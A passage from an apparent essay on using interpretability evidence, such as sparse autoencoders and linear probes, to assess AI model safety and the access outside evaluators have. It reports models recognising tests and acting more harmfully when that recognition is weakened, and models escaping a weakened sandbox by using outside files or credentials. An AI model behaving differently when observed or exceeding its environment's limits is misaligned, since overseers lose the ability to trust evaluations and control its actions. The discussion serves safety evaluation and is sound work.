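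cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a strong one, because a rate of 43% is compatible with a large effect on safety or almost none. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment addressed this directly by comparing behaviour with and without the relevant features.

Other results for the same models offer a partial check. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by going outside that environment. Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same score for recognising tests, so that score doesn't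 explain the difference between them. But the two measurements used different scenarios, and recognition may have had a larger effect in one set than in the other.

Anthropic again rated the risk as low, citing internal research alongside monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts and outside testing. An assessor can't tell from this list whether the rating would have been different without the internal research.

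The methods also need checking by people or tools that don't share their weaknesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the models judging Opus 4.8 came mostly from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Having people score a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the models' scores would help reveal errors that come from those assumptions.

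### Weak results on a practical task

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method, the linear probe, for detecting harmful requests to a language model, including disguised ones. A linear probe works like Schwalbe's concept models and needs labelled examples.

The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

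The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, instead of the original activations. This probe did worse on new kinds of request too, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The absence of a suspicious feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing, as is the failure of a concept model.

Because of this and other studies, DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it still found them useful for debugging. The team used their features to discover that harmful and harmless examples in the training data differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, and corrected this before making the comparison. Designers can use explanations to find such shortcuts, as Zeiler and Fergus demonstrated on an image classifier.

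Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could do this job about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. The two studies share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Probes suit such tasks because people can label examples of the concept. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has listed, such as what makes readers click on a headline.

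This distinction matters to assessors, who often have to find faults that the designer didn't suspect. But the agent in *AuditBench* didn't know the planted behaviours either, and sparse autoencoders still helped it very little on average. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 doesn't settle the question, because the model's own remarks had already made the researchers suspicious. The reply gives a good reason to keep testing the method on unknown faults, but not to treat its failure to find any as evidence that there are none.

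### Who can look inside

Anyone can inspect a model whose weights are public. Sheshadri and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and sparse autoencoders that another company, Goodfire, had released for it. Claude's weights are not public, so an outsider needs Anthropic's cooperation. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 study would require the ability to read and change activations, an earlier version of the model to compare with the final one, and enough computing power to train a sparse autoencoder.

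Outside organisations test Claude models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5. METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Help Net Security lists METR, Frontier Design and the UK institute for Mythos 5.2. But "tested before release" can mean anything from sending prompts to altering activations. An evaluator who could only send prompts could count how often a model mentions being tested, but couldn't weaken the features behind those mentions.

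The version tested also matters. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, notes that METR received an early version of the underlying model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A stronger version can give a cautious estimate of the released model's abilities, but not necessarily of its behaviour, because further training could change how well the model recognises tests.

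Outside evaluators may get better access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic called for the industry to pace the development of the most capable models and committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment. How much these commitments help internal inspection will depend on whether the evaluators can run their own experiments on the weights, choose which versions to compare and publish results that the company dislikes. An evaluator who only reviews the company's measurements can find mistakes in them, but can't easily discover what the company didn't measure.

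### What a safety case would need

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of development includes training, so a developer might have to make this case before continuing to train a model as well as before releasing it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about such safety cases as being at an early stage.

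The Sonnet 4.5 results show where internal evidence could fit. A simple argument for release might contain three claims:

1. The model rarely takes harmful actions in tests.
2. The tests represent the situations it will meet in use.
3. It behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

Ordinary testing supports the first claim. The second requires evidence about how people will use the model, which its activations can't provide. The experiment with weakened features counts against the third, since the rate of harmful actions rose from zero to as much as 9% in one set of tests. Anthropic could still argue that the new model behaves no worse than the previous one, but an assessor would then need a separate reason to accept the previous model's level of risk.

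If training continues, an assessor has to renew some of this evidence. Before comparing versions of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked that its autoencoder reconstructed each version's activations about equally well and used a similar number of features. An assessor would need to repeat this check for each later version. They would also need to repeat the experiment, because a feature can keep its name and strength while its effect on the model's behaviour changes.
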